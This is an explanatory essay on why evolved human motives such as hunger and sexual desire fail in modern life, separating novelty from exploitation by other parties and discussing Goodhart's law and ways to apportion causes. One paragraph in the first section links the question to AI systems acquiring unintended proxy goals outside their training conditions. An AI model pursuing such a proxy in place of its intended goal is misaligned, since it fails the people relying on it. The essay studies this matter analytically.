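# Novelty or exploitation: how to tell why evolved human motives fail in modern life

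## Evolved motives and the two ways they misfire

An evolved motive is a drive, such as hunger, sexual desire or interest in other people, that natural selection favoured because acting on it raised fitness. Fitness is success in passing on genes, through one's own offspring and those of relatives. In rich modern societies, many of these motives no longer have that effect. Hunger leads many people to become obese. Sexual desire persists while birth rates in many countries fall well below the level needed to replace the population. Interest in other people, which once helped to win allies and mates, now keeps some users in front of a screen longer than they want.

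Researchers give two broad explanations for why evolved motives fail in modern life. One is that conditions changed without anyone targeting human weaknesses, as with cheap food or reliable contraception. The other is that a person or company learns what triggers a motive and profits by triggering it. Both can affect the same person at the same meal, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to a failure.

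### Why selection favours proxies

Fitness is a property of inherited designs, such as a tongue that responds to sugar. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, denied that it is a property of individuals, and in particular that it is the number of offspring an individual happens to produce. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, define it as the outcome to expect from a design, whatever happens to any one bearer. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe two ways a design can spread. It can make its bearer more likely to have offspring, or it can do the same for the bearer's kin, who are more likely than other people to carry the same design.

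Natural selection begins with a random mutation that alters, for example, a taste receptor or a brain circuit. If its carriers leave more copies of it on average, the altered version becomes more common and may eventually replace the alternatives. This process produces a mechanism that operates in whatever environment the individual is born into, and no step in it adjusts one individual's behaviour to one situation.

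Such a mechanism has to rely on signals available at the time. A forager cannot wait thirty years to learn whether eating a fruit led to more grandchildren. Sweetness can be tasted at the first bite, and sweet foods were usually nourishing in ancestral conditions, so a liking for sweetness spread. Sweetness is a proxy, something that people pursue in place of the real target because the two used to go together. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes the same arrangement in many systems. A slow outer test of the real target, such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive success, shapes a fast inner process that needs little data and can be wrong.

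Human minds therefore contain many modest goals. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* gives the examples "stay warm" and "protect your infant", and Tooby and Cosmides add that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computing system. That claim is open to doubt, since an adult who has read some genetics can decide to have as many descendants as possible. What follows needs only the weaker claim that nobody is born with such a goal, which is hard to dispute. Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers, and they illustrate the difference with a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. The useful question is what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. It is a mistake to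 ask how the salt raises Susan's fitness.

Richard Alexander and Paul Turke, whom Tooby and Cosmides cite as holding somewhat contrary views, gave more weight to how well present behaviour serves present fitness. One can also defend the language of maximising by saying that organisms pursue fitness by executing adaptations, acting on expectations formed in the past. The two descriptions predict much the same behaviour in a familiar environment, so deciding between them requires observing behaviour in a new one. *Adaptation executors*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, offers such a test. If taste tracked fitness, people whose diets have too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, but they do not.

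### When the environment changes

A small change in the environment can make a proxy fail. Mating with a sibling raises the risk of genetic disease in the children, so natural selection favoured a way of recognising siblings. Humans appear to treat anyone who shared their life closely in the first several years as kin, and sexual interest in that person fades. This cue was reliable among hunter-gatherers. Israeli kibbutzim then raised unrelated children together in small groups from the earliest ages, and according to Tooby and Cosmides, those children grew up with little sexual interest in one another, although nothing prevented them from marrying. The mechanism worked as before, but the children who grew up together were no longer relatives.

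Tooby and Cosmides define a trait's environment of evolutionary adaptedness as a statistical composite of the conditions relevant to that trait while selection was shaping it, weighted by how often those conditions occurred and how much they affected fitness. The term does not refer to the African savannah or any other place. Each trait has its own composite, so the modern world can be novel for one trait and familiar for another.

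The philosopher Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines evolutionary mismatch as a change of environment that stops an evolved trait from producing the effect selection favoured it for, or impairs its ability to do so. He distinguishes four ways this can happen. A trait may fail to develop, as when thalidomide in the womb stunts the arms. It may develop but have no effect, like a pale moth's camouflage on trees darkened by factory smoke. An animal may misread its surroundings, or it may read them correctly but respond in a way that no longer has the result it once did.

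Human motives mostly go wrong in the last two ways. In Cofnas's classification, food with refined sugar gives a familiar signal at an unfamiliar strength, and food with artificial sweetener gives the signal without the sugar. People misread the signal in both cases. Contraception fits better under responses that no longer lead to the old result. Cofnas describes reproduction as a chain in which each step sets up the next, from courtship to mating to fertilised eggs to parental care. When a couple uses contraception, the chain stops after mating, even though they have not misread any signal.

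This definition is neutral about harm. On an island without cats, mice's ways of escaping cats have no effect, so they count as mismatched even though the mice are better off there. An earlier definition by Lloyd, Wilson and Sober, which Cofnas rejects, counted only harmful cases. Critics of his version answer that doctors and psychologists use the word "mismatch" precisely to explain harm, and that a sweet tooth may still be doing its job by getting people to eat sugar, even while it makes them ill. Some of these critics instead call a trait mismatched if it increased fitness in the ancestral environment and reduces it now. The dispute depends partly on how the trait's job is described, since a sweet tooth succeeds if its job is to find sugar but often fails if its job is to secure nourishment. The neutral definition is more convenient for causal questions because it leaves harm to be studied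 separately. That matters most with low fertility, where a couple who choose to have one child may be doing badly in terms of fitness but very well by their own standards.

Most evolved traits still work in new surroundings, and a theory of why some fail has to allow for that. Often they work because the conditions they depend on have not changed. Light behaves as it did a million years ago, so eyes still work in modern surroundings. Other traits evolved under conditions that kept changing, so selection favoured flexibility. The immune system produces a great variety of antibodies at random and multiplies the ones that succeed, which lets it deal with germs that no ancestor met. One hypothesis is that human reasoning has a similar origin, since the climate and landscape of East Africa varied greatly while the human lineage evolved there. Biologists can describe such traits as having mismatch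 resistance, meaning that they are relatively unlikely to become harmful to fitness as conditions move away from the ancestral ones. Mismatch resistance is a matter of degree, and a trait that has worked well so far may still fail in the next environment.

Even if human reasoning copes well with new environments, it does not stop the motives it serves from misfiring. Someone who wants a cake can competently find a bakery, compare prices and arrange a delivery in a setting no ancestor knew, but the taste they are satisfying dates from a time when sugar was scarce. Flexible reasoning in pursuit of old goals can reduce people's fitness more than clumsy reasoning would.

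### Tinbergen's dummies

In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, published an article on how a greylag goose retrieves an egg. Dewey (2007) explains in an introduction to psychology that the movement follows a fixed pattern and, once triggered, runs to completion. Lorenz showed that a gigantic egg also triggered it.

Tinbergen and his students then made dummies to find out which features an animal responds to. They offered birds plaster eggs of various sizes and markings, and most birds preferred eggs that were larger, more strongly coloured and more boldly marked than their own. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples chose to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, which was so large that they kept sliding off. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Tinbergen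 measured this pecking and found that a red knitting needle with three white bands drew a stronger response than an accurate three-dimensional model of the parent's head. His pupil Gerard Baerends continued the work in the 1950s and 1960s with gulls on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he replaced real eggs with fake ones, about two hundred of them decorated with different patterns and others that were giant or square.

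A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. Cofnas notes that an object can also draw this stronger response by combining several triggers whose effects add up, so that it seems to be a very clear example of a type it does not belong to.

Selection left such preferences in place even though a bird on a polka-dotted dummy raises no chicks. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of shell-dwelling cichlid fish, gives two possible reasons. Under natural conditions, the benefits of preferring slightly more than the normal size may outweigh the harm of sometimes choosing something too large. Alternatively, the stimulus may exploit a bias in the senses, whether or not selection acts on the preference itself. The researchers offered the fish printed replicas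 of snail shells, with features up to three standard deviations beyond the average. The most common pattern was a preference that kept rising to the most extreme replica. Shells that extreme could still occur in nature, so the experiment did not test for a supernormal stimulus. It does suggest how one could arise, because a preference with no upper limit does little harm where extreme shells are hardly ever available.

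A supernormal stimulus can arise without an exploiter. Entomologists reported in 1983 that males of the beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* tried to mate with discarded brown beer bottles studded with small glass beads. The manufacturer made the bottles for beer drinkers and gained nothing from attracting beetles.

### Moths and cuckoos

The beetles fail for the same kind of reason as moths that circle a street lamp. Many flying insects probably keep level by turning their backs to the brightest part of their view, which at night used to be the sky. Near a lamp, the same reflex tilts a moth's back towards the light and keeps it circling. This is a reflex rather than a motive, but motives can fail in the same way. The failure is novelty-driven, meaning that it comes from new conditions that nobody selected for their effect on the response. Town councils install lamps so that people can see, and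 they would leave the lamps as they are even if every moth began to ignore them.

Other failures are exploitation-driven, meaning that another party selected something because it triggers the response, and that party gains. For example, the female cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of another species, such as a reed warbler, and the warblers feed the chick that hatches. One cuckoo chick can make begging calls that resemble those of a whole brood of warblers, and the parents work harder to feed it. Cuckoos whose chicks drew more food left more descendants, so the call has its present form because of its effect on warblers. This doesn't require any cuckoo to intend it. If warblers stopped responding to the call, it would lose its advantage and would probably change over generations.

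The cuckoo chick's begging call works on particular hosts. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played recorded cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. They expected the parents to bring more food, but none of the calls had that effect. The males fed their young less often, and the females did so only when they heard cuckoo chicks reared by the usual hosts. These results would fit if selection had tuned the call to the cuckoo's regular hosts, but the experiment does not establish why the swallows fed their young less.

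The cuckoo's regular hosts also evolve, and because both species change over generations, the hosts have time to develop defences. Hosts that throw out strange eggs raise more of their own young, which favours cuckoos whose eggs look like the host's, which in turn favours hosts that are better at telling the eggs apart. The chick's call is limited too, since theoretical work suggests that exaggerating it beyond a certain threshold would give the parasite away.

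People cannot evolve defences fast enough against exploitation by other people. A food company can try many recipes in a year, and a website can compare two versions of a page in days, while a human generation takes a quarter of a century or more. As LessWrong argues about taste, evolution is too slow to have adapted people to such recent conditions. Exploiting others' evolved responses is ancient, but people can now do it much faster. People also have quicker defences, such as habit, warning one another and law, though how well these keep up varies.

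The relative roles of novelty and exploitation are most worth working out for three human failures, which are obesity, very low fertility and compulsive media use. Food has become abundant, and companies also design it to sell. Contraception separated sex from reproduction without anyone gaining by tricking its users, but other parties now compete for the time and money that people would spend on children. Social media are new, and the companies that run them also test what keeps people watching.

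The split matters for AI because one argument for expecting trained systems to acquire unintended goals uses humans as its precedent. Selection for fitness gave animals drives such as hunger and lust, as Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* recounts, and people now satisfy those drives in ways that do nothing for fitness. If new conditions alone caused most of the human failures, the precedent is relevant to any AI system that operates outside its training conditions. If exploiters caused most of them, it is relevant mainly to systems that face someone searching for their weaknesses.

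## Deciding whether a cause is novelty or exploitation

Street lamps are a clear case of novelty, and cuckoo chicks are a clear case of exploitation. Most of what people eat, watch and buy falls somewhere between the two, because several parties shaped it for different reasons. A chocolate bar, for example, was shaped by crop breeders, sugar refiners, recipe writers, shopkeepers who stopped ordering the bars that sold badly, and customers who bought the rest. To decide whether the bar exploits a taste for sweetness, we have to find out what each of them chose and by what standard.

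Each of them is part of an optimiser, meaning any process that tries out variants and keeps those that score best on some measure. An optimiser may be intentional, as when a baker adjusts a recipe, or unintentional, as when cuckoo calls change over generations. The measure is the most useful thing to find out. The baker keeps the loaf that customers like, and natural selection keeps the call that brings more food.

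### Three questions

Someone who suspects that a product or practice exploits an evolved motive can ask:

1. Did a person or process select it from among variants?
2. Was the measure in that selection a human response, such as liking, buying, eating more or watching longer?
3. Did the selecting party gain from a response that costs the person who has it?

A failure is exploitation-driven if its cause was selected from among variants, the selection was based on how people respond, and an outside party gains at the person's expense. If either of the first two conditions is not met, the failure is novelty-driven. If only the third is not met, the failure belongs in a separate category, self-directed search.

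Variants are usually easy to find, since nearly every manufactured product has rivals and earlier versions. Identifying the measure takes more care, because selection for one property brings other properties along with it. The philosopher Sober illustrates this with a toy that lets marbles fall through round holes. If all the round marbles happen to be red and the square ones are other colours, only red marbles get through, but the toy still sorts for shape, because a round green marble would have passed too. The same check works on products. Suppose a high-yielding variety of wheat spreads, and its flour also happens to make softer bread, which people eat more of. If a variety with the same yield but without the softer bread would have spread just as far, farmers selected for yield and the softer bread was a side effect.

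The third question needs a standard for judging harm, which could be the person's fitness or their own well-being or values. These can conflict, as when a couple choose to have one child. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) distinguishes the two standards and counts eating large quantities of processed sugar as bad on both. The person's own well-being or values are the better standard for judging exploitation, because a fitness standard would count every pharmacist who sells condoms as an exploiter.

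To count as exploitation, the seller's gain must also depend on the part of the response that does harm, since every seller gains from a sale. One way to check is to imagine that customers stopped at the point they would choose on a calm day. Most bookshops would lose little revenue, but cigarette makers would lose a great deal, since many smokers say they want to quit.

Li and colleagues offer the closest existing classification. They call a mismatch forced when a new environment is imposed on an organism, and hijacked when a mechanism favours a novel stimulus over the kind it evolved to process. Their natural example of hijacking is cuckoo chicks that draw food away from the host's young, and their human-made example is candy that people prefer to fruit. Despite the name, hijacking does not require anyone to exploit the organism. The beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles fit the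 definition well, although no brewer gained. The distinction is based on how the organism responds, so it does not identify who, if anyone, shaped the stimulus to get that response.

### Degrees of optimisation

Few real cases have a clear yes or no answer to all three questions, so a scale of how closely the selection followed the human response describes them more accurately.

By-products that nobody selected are at the novelty end of the range. For example, an office worker sits for eight hours because the work is at a desk, not because an employer compared ways of making staff sedentary.

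Other things were heavily optimised, but for a different goal. Crop breeders select for yield, and food manufacturers look for formulations that stay edible for months. Similarly, the makers of antibacterial products may have tested many compounds, but for how well they killed bacteria. Li and colleagues cite evidence that infants' immune systems need exposure to bacteria to develop properly, and that very clean surroundings are associated with more childhood asthma and allergies. Such harm can be large and still be due to novelty, because the makers were optimising for something else.

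When shops choose products by their sales, customers' responses influence what is sold. Suppose that a hundred bakeries each make a slightly different biscuit, and that none of them knows why customers prefer one to another. Shops reorder the biscuits that sell and drop the rest, and bakeries copy the ones that remain. After some years, the biscuits on sale will have moved towards whatever makes people buy again, which may be flavour, a low price, a good tin, or a mixture of fat and sugar that is hard to stop eating. Because sales depend on all these things together, this selection is slow and noisy, and some of the changes it produces are good for the customer.

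A company that tests recipes on tasters removes much of the noise by having a panel rate many versions of one product while price and packaging stay the same. It then launches the winner, which need not be the most extreme version. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar, and honey poured over an equal weight of animal fat has far more sugar and fat than ice cream, which typically has about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat. In one experiment, the best-liked ice cream had roughly 15 per cent of each. When a preference peaks somewhere in the middle, abundant sugar and fat are not enough to produce the favourite recipe, so somebody has to search for it.

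At the far end of the scale, software searches separately for each person. A social media service's ranked feed predicts how a user will respond to each post or video, shows the items with the highest predictions, and uses the user's behaviour to make the next predictions. Unlike a recipe, which has to suit many tasters at once, a feed can find a weakness that only one user has. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes social media algorithms as exploiting the brain's reward mechanisms through unpredictable rewards, endless scrolling and optimisation for engagement, meaning the attention that users give. But personal search does not by itself make a system exploitative. If a service ranked items by what users later said was worth their time, the answer to the third question might be different.

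### How markets exploit people without intending to

In the biscuit example, the answer to all three questions can be yes without anyone planning it. If the biscuits that stay on the market are the ones people regret eating, the bakeries gain from a response that harms their customers, even if every baker believes they are just making good biscuits. Hendlin (2018) allows for this in advertising and the attention economy, describing surroundings full of signs "intentionally and unintentionally oriented to capture our agency".

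Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, blames this kind of competition for online games so absorbing that people have died after playing for days without rest. He argues that companies compete on temptation. A company that makes its game 5 per cent more addictive may take half of a competitor's customers, so its rivals have to follow. Yudkowsky doubts that the pressure stops once players lose their jobs and can no longer pay, and cites the candy bar as a product that companies kept making more tempting after it began to harm its buyers. People can taste sugar, salt and fat, but not whether a food is healthy, so companies have a much weaker incentive to make it healthy.

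He also answers the objection that people can just say no. Resisting temptation takes effort, and willpower evolved to deal with the temptations hunter-gatherers faced. More tentatively, he extends the argument to birth rates, because businesses keep offering better alternatives to having children, while chores such as changing nappies have become no more appealing.

Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, not measurements. He also claims that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment, but the figures for honey and animal fat contradict this, at least for sugar and fat. His point about incentives still holds, because it requires only that buyers respond to taste more readily than to health.

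Some readers raised a more serious objection in the comments, that people can avoid products they know will tempt them. One had never bought the online game *World of Warcraft* because they expected to become addicted. If enough vulnerable people do the same, games that are too addictive will lose sales. Another said that people who find candy too tempting can choose workplaces without candy machines. According to this reader, economists' models repeatedly show that such precautions are good enough unless people underestimate their own lack of self-control. Others replied that supermarkets line their checkouts with sweets, and that addiction treatment usually begins with patients admitting they underestimated the problem.

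So the dispute depends on whether people foresee their own responses. If they do, a company can win customers by helping them hold back, but otherwise products that take advantage of them will sell better. Someone judging a particular product can therefore look for signs that buyers were surprised by how much they used it.

### Self-directed search

People also do self-directed search, which means looking for new ways to satisfy their own motives, with no outside party gaining at their expense. A cook who adjusts a stew over many evenings is optimising it for a human response, but the benefit goes to the cook and the guests.

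Ice cream began largely in this way. At a feast in Windsor in 1671, only the king's table had any. A London recipe book from 1718 had instructions for packing tins of plain or sweetened cream into a pail of ice and salt. By 1789, a confectioner's book included 31 ice cream recipes, among them brown breadcrumb and Parmesan, which looks like trial and error. Cooks wanted to please themselves and their guests, and confectioners wanted customers to enjoy the result. In the twentieth century, cheap refrigeration spread ice cream around the world, and chains competed on the number of flavours. A home recipe therefore belongs under self-directed search, while an industrial brand may belong under exploitation if its makers profit from people eating more than they want to. Some writers on AI suggest that a liking for ice cream is also a misgeneralisation, but that is a separate question.

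Chemists and doctors searched far more systematically for the contraceptive pill. In 1951, chemists made norethisterone, a synthetic version of the hormone progesterone. *Antiandrogenic and antimineralocorticoid health benefits of COC containing newer progestogens* reports that it was about twenty times as potent as the older compound ethisterone, and lists several rival compounds, some of which later disappeared from the market. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger and Katharine McCormick, a wealthy supporter, paid for research by the biologists Gregory Pincus and Min Chueh Chang. According to *Turning scientific serendipity into discoveries in breast cancer research and treatment*, Chang evaluated the candidate hormones, John Rock ran the clinical trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill in June 1960.

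Refinement of the pill continued after its approval. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis* reports that the first pill contained 9.85 milligrams of a progestogen and 150 micrograms of an oestrogen. Present pills contain 0.1 to 3 milligrams of progestogen and 20 to 50 micrograms of oestrogen, and one reason for lowering the oestrogen was to reduce the risk of blood clots. Throughout, the pills were judged by whether they prevented pregnancy at an acceptable risk, which is what users wanted. The first pill's manufacturer, G. D. Searle, made money by supplying that. An exploiter has no reason to make a product serve its users' interests better unless they would otherwise leave.

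Researchers did not tell the Puerto Rican women in early trials of the pill about possible health risks. That was exploitation in the ordinary sense, but it did not work through an evolved motive. The pill may also have effects that nobody chose. Li and colleagues cite studies in which pill use was associated with altered partner preferences and more jealousy, but these correlations do not show that the pill caused either.

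People can also harm themselves by making or seeking out what they want. When someone distils spirits at home and drinks too much, nobody is exploiting them. The case does not fit novelty well either, because the drinker made the spirit strong on purpose. Rules against manipulative selling would not prevent this kind of harm, so anyone who counts it as exploitation will overestimate what such rules can achieve.

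### Goodhart's law

Writers on economics and AI discuss similar failures under the name Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, when schools treat test scores as the target, teachers teach to the test and the scores become a worse measure of education (*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, 2023). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, two of which, extremal and adversarial, resemble novelty and exploitation.

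In the extremal form, selecting on a proxy leads to a region where the proxy's old relation to the goal no longer holds. A simple model has a goal *G* and a proxy *M*. When *M* is at or below a threshold *a*, *G* = *M* + *x*, and above it, *G* = *M* + *y*. Let *M* be the sweetness of a food and *G* its nourishment. Foragers who choose the sweetest fruit do well if all the fruit they find lies below *a*. Refined sugar lies above *a*, where *y* is much lower than *x*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, adds that such failures often come with little or no warning, because behaviour changes sharply at the boundary.

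In the adversarial form, an agent with different goals causes the breakdown. Manheim and Garrabrant's model for one version fits food quite well. An eater needs nourishment *G*ᴿ but chooses by taste, *M*ᴿ = *G*ᴿ + *X*, where *X* is whatever else affects the taste. A manufacturer earns *G*ᴬ on a food and favours foods with a high value of *M*ᴬ = *G*ᴬ × *X*, which are profitable and taste good for reasons other than nourishment. If *X* averages zero over all possible foods and has nothing to do with profit, *M*ᴬ is uncorrelated with profit across those foods. The manufacturer's rule works only because eaters choose by taste, since *X* is mostly positive in the foods they choose, and among those foods a higher *M*ᴬ goes with a higher profit.

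Manheim and Garrabrant's account fits evolved motives only loosely. They define a Goodhart effect by reference to a goal that a "regulator" intends, but natural selection intends nothing, and an eater may want the taste for its own sake. Their adversarial agent also acts "knowing" how the regulator will select, whereas the bakeries in the biscuit example don't know this. Manheim later wrote in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* that the adversarial part was incomplete and depended too much on the picture of an agent and a regulator. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists more ways in which several parties can produce such failures, including accidental steering, which is closer to blind market selection.

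The two forms also overlap. An adversary can do damage by creating an extremal effect, as a candy maker does by making candy sweeter than any fruit. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the extremal form has a statistical definition while the adversarial form depends on agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive. Manheim replied that all multi-agent failures are ultimately single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, the extremal label describes how a proxy diverged from its goal, while the adversarial label identifies who caused the divergence. Evidence that a food is far sweeter than anything our ancestors ate therefore doesn't settle whether the cause is novelty or exploitation.

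Contraception is closer to a third form, causal Goodhart, in which someone intervenes on a link between the proxy and the goal. In this case, it is the link between sex and birth. Contraception does not fit the other two forms because sex has not become extreme and no adversary is involved.

### Ten cases

Ten familiar cases are classified below by the harm or loss of fitness that people most often attribute to each. Fair judges would differ most on cases where one thing reached people through several kinds of selection, or where users disagree about whether it harms them.

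| Case | Best classification | Reason | Would fair judges differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined sugar | Novelty | Refiners select for purity and yield, and the cheap result meets a taste that evolved when sugar was scarce. | Yes. Food companies add it because sweeter products sell. |
| Crisps | Exploitation | Makers choose flavour and crunch by tasting and sales, and gain when people finish the packet. | Little, for large brands |
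| The Pill | Self-directed search | Researchers selected it for preventing pregnancy safely, as its users wanted. | Little, if users set the standard of cost |
| Television | Exploitation, where advertising pays for it | Broadcasters keep programmes that hold large audiences and sell the viewers' attention. | Yes. Many viewers are glad of the time, and public broadcasters have other aims. |
| Ranked feed | Exploitation | Software selects by each user's response, and the company earns more when users stay longer. | Yes, about how much it costs users |
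| Cars | Novelty | Makers and buyers select for speed, comfort and price, and nobody profits from drivers' weaker legs. | Little |
| Cigarettes | Exploitation | Makers adjusted nicotine to sustain addiction, as a US federal court found in 2006. | Little |
| Electric light | Novelty | Makers select lamps for brightness, cost and long life, and lost sleep is a by-product. | Little |
| Ice cream | Self-directed search | Cooks developed it to please themselves and their guests. | Yes. Industrial brands also select on tasters and sales. |
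| Private tutoring | Self-directed search | Parents look for ways to help their own children, and much of the pressure comes from other parents doing the same. | Yes. Tutoring firms profit from parents' fear that a child will fall behind. |

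## Calculating how much each cause contributes

Crisps may exploit a taste for salt and fat, but that does not show how much obesity they cause. If nobody had tested crisp recipes on tasters, people with cheap bread, oil and sugar might have become almost as fat. Judging how much exploitation contributes requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if one cause had been absent and the others had stayed the same. Several counterfactuals are possible for the same failure, and they can give very different answers.

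### Four scenarios

Suppose a country can have novelty, exploitation, both or neither. Novelty here means cheap, plentiful food and little need for physical effort. Exploitation means foods and advertising that companies selected because they make people eat more than they want to. The table below gives the share of adults who are obese in each of the four cases. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

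| | No exploitation | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| **No novelty** | 10% | 12% |
| **Novelty** | 22% | 40% |

The obesity rate is 40 per cent in today's world, which has both causes, and 10 per cent in the world with neither. One way to measure each cause's share of this 30-point rise is to remove that cause from today's world and see how far obesity falls. Removing exploitation lowers obesity to 22 per cent, a fall of 18 points, or 60 per cent of the rise. Removing novelty instead lowers it to 12 per cent, a fall of 28 points, or 93 per cent of the rise. The two shares add up to 153 per cent.

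Another way is to start from the world with neither cause and add each cause on its own. Exploitation then adds 2 points, or 7 per cent of the rise, and novelty adds 12 points, or 40 per cent. These shares total only 47 per cent.

All these sums are correct. Someone who says that exploitation caused 60 per cent of the rise and someone who says 7 per cent may agree on every number in the table. They disagree only about whether to judge exploitation by its effect when food is scarce or when it is cheap. In the invented country, exploitation has little effect where food is scarce, because a perfected biscuit cannot fatten people who can seldom afford one. Where food is cheap, its effect is nine times as large.

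### Why the shares overlap

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease. Each condition in the set is a component cause. For example, a lamp lights up when the switch is on, the power is connected, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. People tend to call the switch the cause because it is usually the last condition to change, but the lamp needs all four. Most diseases have several sufficient causes, and these can share component causes.

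Some people in the invented country would become obese with cheap food alone, a few with exploitation alone, and others only with both. Suppose that neither cause protects anyone, and that cheap food alone and exploitation alone would cause obesity in different people. Then 16 adults in every 100 are obese only because both causes are present. Both calculations count these 16, because removing either exploitation or novelty would have prevented their obesity. This is why 18 and 28 add up to 46 rather than 30.

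The number of adults who need both causes could be slightly higher. If 2 in every 100 adults would become obese from either cause alone, 18 would need both, and the table would be the same. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe an analysis by Greenland and Poole that lists 16 possible patterns of response to two causes, because each person either has the outcome or does not in each of four scenarios. Four percentages cannot show how many people follow each pattern.

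Rothman and Greenland give a hypothetical example with head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 people per year, there is 1 case among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75 per cent) and alcohol for 8 (67 per cent). Drinking multiplies the risk by three, smoking by four, and the two together by twelve, so a statistical model based on ratios would show no interaction between them. The shares still overlap, so a report of "no interaction" is not enough to justify adding them together.

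Overlap of this size also occurs in real data. *Genetic associations with temporal shifts in obesity and severe obesity* (Brandkvist, Bjørngaard and colleagues, 2020) combined genetic data with repeated weight measurements from 67,110 people in one region of Norway. It estimated obesity among 35-year-old men in 1966 and 2019, comparing the tenth of the population with the lowest genetic predisposition to a high body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by height in metres squared) with the tenth with the highest.

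| | 1966 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Least predisposed tenth** | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| **Most predisposed tenth** | 14.2% | 39.6% |

The same calculation works for novelty and exploitation as for the two causes in this example, genes and a changed environment. The obesity rate among the most genetically predisposed men in 2019 was 38.7 percentage points higher than among the least predisposed men in 1966. Changing only the environment back to that of 1966 removes 25.4 of those points, and changing only the predisposition to the lowest level removes 33.1, so the two shares add up to 151 per cent. This assumes that the men of 1966 show how common obesity would have been among today's men in the old environment. Brandkvist and colleagues also note that they applied a modern genetic score to the past, and that the older participants had to survive until the 1990s or later to give a blood sample.

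The shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent, because a case can have more than one cause. Rothman and Greenland point out that the sum has "no upper limit", and that some critics overlooked this in a dispute about cancer. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40 per cent of cancer. The critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that far less than 40 per cent was left. It would be the same mistake to argue that, because abundance explains 93 per cent of the rise in obesity, food companies cannot be responsible for more than 7 per cent.

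### Lewontin's argument

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Lewontin (1974) distinguished two tasks that people often confuse: finding out which of two alternative causes produced a case, and dividing a single result among causes that acted together. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, we cannot quantify their separate contributions to an individual result.

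Researchers often try to get around this problem with analysis of variance, which divides the differences among people into parts associated with each factor. Lewontin objected that this method describes how a result varies within one population, not the result itself, and that the answer depends on how common each factor is in that population.

Suppose, using the invented numbers, that the causes work in the same way in three countries. In the first, everyone has cheap food and half also face exploitation. The obesity rate is 22 per cent without exploitation and 40 per cent with it, so the analysis assigns the whole difference to exploitation. In the second, everyone faces exploitation and half have cheap food. The rate is 12 per cent without cheap food and 40 per cent with it, so the analysis assigns the whole difference to novelty. In the third, everyone faces both, so neither factor explains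 any of the differences between people.

Lewontin allowed one exception, when the effects add up. If obesity with both causes were 24 per cent instead of 40, exploitation would add 2 points and novelty 12, whichever was added first, and the division would be the same for everyone. He warned against assuming this without evidence, because an analysis of one population over a narrow range of conditions usually underestimates the interaction. Optimised food is unlikely to be an exception, since its effect presumably depends on how much of it people can afford.

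### Averaging over both orders

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley's method for sharing a group's gains among its members can also divide a joint effect among its causes. The Shapley split is the average of what each cause contributes across every order in which the causes could be added. If novelty is added first, it contributes 12 points and exploitation then contributes 18. If exploitation is added first, it contributes 2 points and novelty then contributes 28. The averages are 20 points for novelty and 10 for exploitation.

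| Calculation | Novelty | Exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each from today's world | 28 points (93%) | 18 points (60%) | 153% |
| Add each to a world with neither | 12 points (40%) | 2 points (7%) | 47% |
| Novelty first, then exploitation | 12 points (40%) | 18 points (60%) | 100% |
| Exploitation first, then novelty | 28 points (93%) | 2 points (7%) | 100% |
| Shapley split | 20 points (67%) | 10 points (33%) | 100% |

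Epidemiologists use the same average. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) show in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* that the contributions in any one order add up to the joint effect, so the averages across orders do too.

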